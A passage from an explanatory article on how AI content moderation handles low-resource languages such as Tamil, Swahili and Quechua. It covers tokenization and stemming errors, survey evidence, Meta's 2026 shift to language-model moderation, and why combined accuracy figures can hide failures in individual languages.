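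Software that reduces words to their roots causes another kind of error. One tool shortened *mulaicchu*, a Tamil word for nipples often used in sexual harassment, to *mulai-* ("sprout"), and the model then ignored it. Language models read a prompt without this step, but word-overlap searches such as BM25 often use it. A search for posts similar to a sexual insult might then return posts about gardening.

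A prompt can't change how a model splits words into fragments. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). Common methods split words by how often sequences of letters occur in the training text, so with little Quechua text the cuts may fall inside these parts. A Quechua linguist reported much better results after switching to a method based on grammar, but gave no figures. The models the specialists criticised by name were older encoders, such as multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Current language models also split words by frequency, but they were trained on far more text, so the interviews don't show how much the problem still matters.

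Prompting removes one obstacle the specialists described. Swahili researchers and engineers couldn't buy the processors they needed in Kenya or Tanzania and relied on contacts in the United States for access. Using a hosted model requires only an internet connection and a fee for each request.

### Causes without error rates

Interviews are good evidence about causes that test scores can't reveal. A former Meta employee told Shahid and colleagues that the company's safety team prioritized the United States because most revenue came from Western markets. This helps explain why a company with plenty of Swahili posts might still have few good Swahili labels.

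The interviews can show that a model may miss a particular word, but not how often such errors happen. Shahid and colleagues recruited specialists partly through other participants, and people remember striking failures better than routine successes.

In the survey by Elswah and colleagues, about 58% of Tamil respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22% of Swahili respondents. These figures aren't error rates, because they count people rather than posts and some of the removals may have been correct. A low figure could also mean that a platform checks very little. Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated.

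To measure errors, researchers need a sample of posts, the platform's decisions on them and independent labels from native speakers. Researchers could measure Bluesky's performance because it makes its posts and moderation labels public.

### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" for more of its moderation and rely less on outside firms. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

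Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but it doesn't list the languages. The 98% is a share of people, so it may leave out many small languages. If six billion people are online, the other 2% are 120 million people, far more than the roughly 10 million who speak Quechua. Many Quechua speakers also know Spanish, so Meta may count them as covered. Coverage also doesn't mean accuracy, since a model can return an answer for text in a language it handles badly.

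*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) summarises Financial Times reports that Meta will automate most moderation by the end of 2026. According to those reports, language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten, but only for certain types of content. Meta's own announcement contains no such target and promises to use the new systems only where they consistently beat existing methods. People will still make some decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

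Meta's models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers, according to heise and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise adds that these included decisions on appeals. Training differs from few-shot prompting but depends on the same kind of labels. Appeals can correct wrongful removals, but they are less likely to correct a moderator's failure to recognise a slur, because the person who posted it has no reason to appeal. If Meta's data includes decisions like those Quechua moderators described, its models may have learned the same gaps.

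Testing could miss these gaps too. Meta explains in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible check if those reviewers know the dialect, but otherwise a model that recognises a local insult will appear to have made a mistake. Meta doesn't explain how it matches reviewers to dialects.

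### Accuracy figures that combine all languages

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's new moderation systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

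Both accounts could be true. Suppose humans make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the new system makes twice as many as humans do in a language that accounts for 1% of decisions. The system would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall if it made about 14% fewer in the other languages.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. This figure is another average, and its denominator is all posts, not removed posts. If Meta removes 1% of posts, up to a tenth of its removals could be wrong, and if it removes 0.2%, up to half could be. Meta could remove every post in a language that makes up 0.05% of its content and stay under 0.1%, as long as its mistakes elsewhere were rare enough. The figure also leaves out violations that Meta failed to remove.

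Meta's two March statements on the new systems and its summary of the integrity reports give no accuracy figure for any single language and do not mention tests of few-shot prompts. The examples of early success involve scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not hate speech.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, may be able to fill part of this gap. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, it responded to the March plan by calling for regular audits based on actual performance. On 1 October 2026 it opened an inquiry into moderation with language models, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked for research on low-resource languages and for ways to audit these systems. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to ask for results by language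 that outside researchers cannot see. It hasn't said whether its report will include any of these results.
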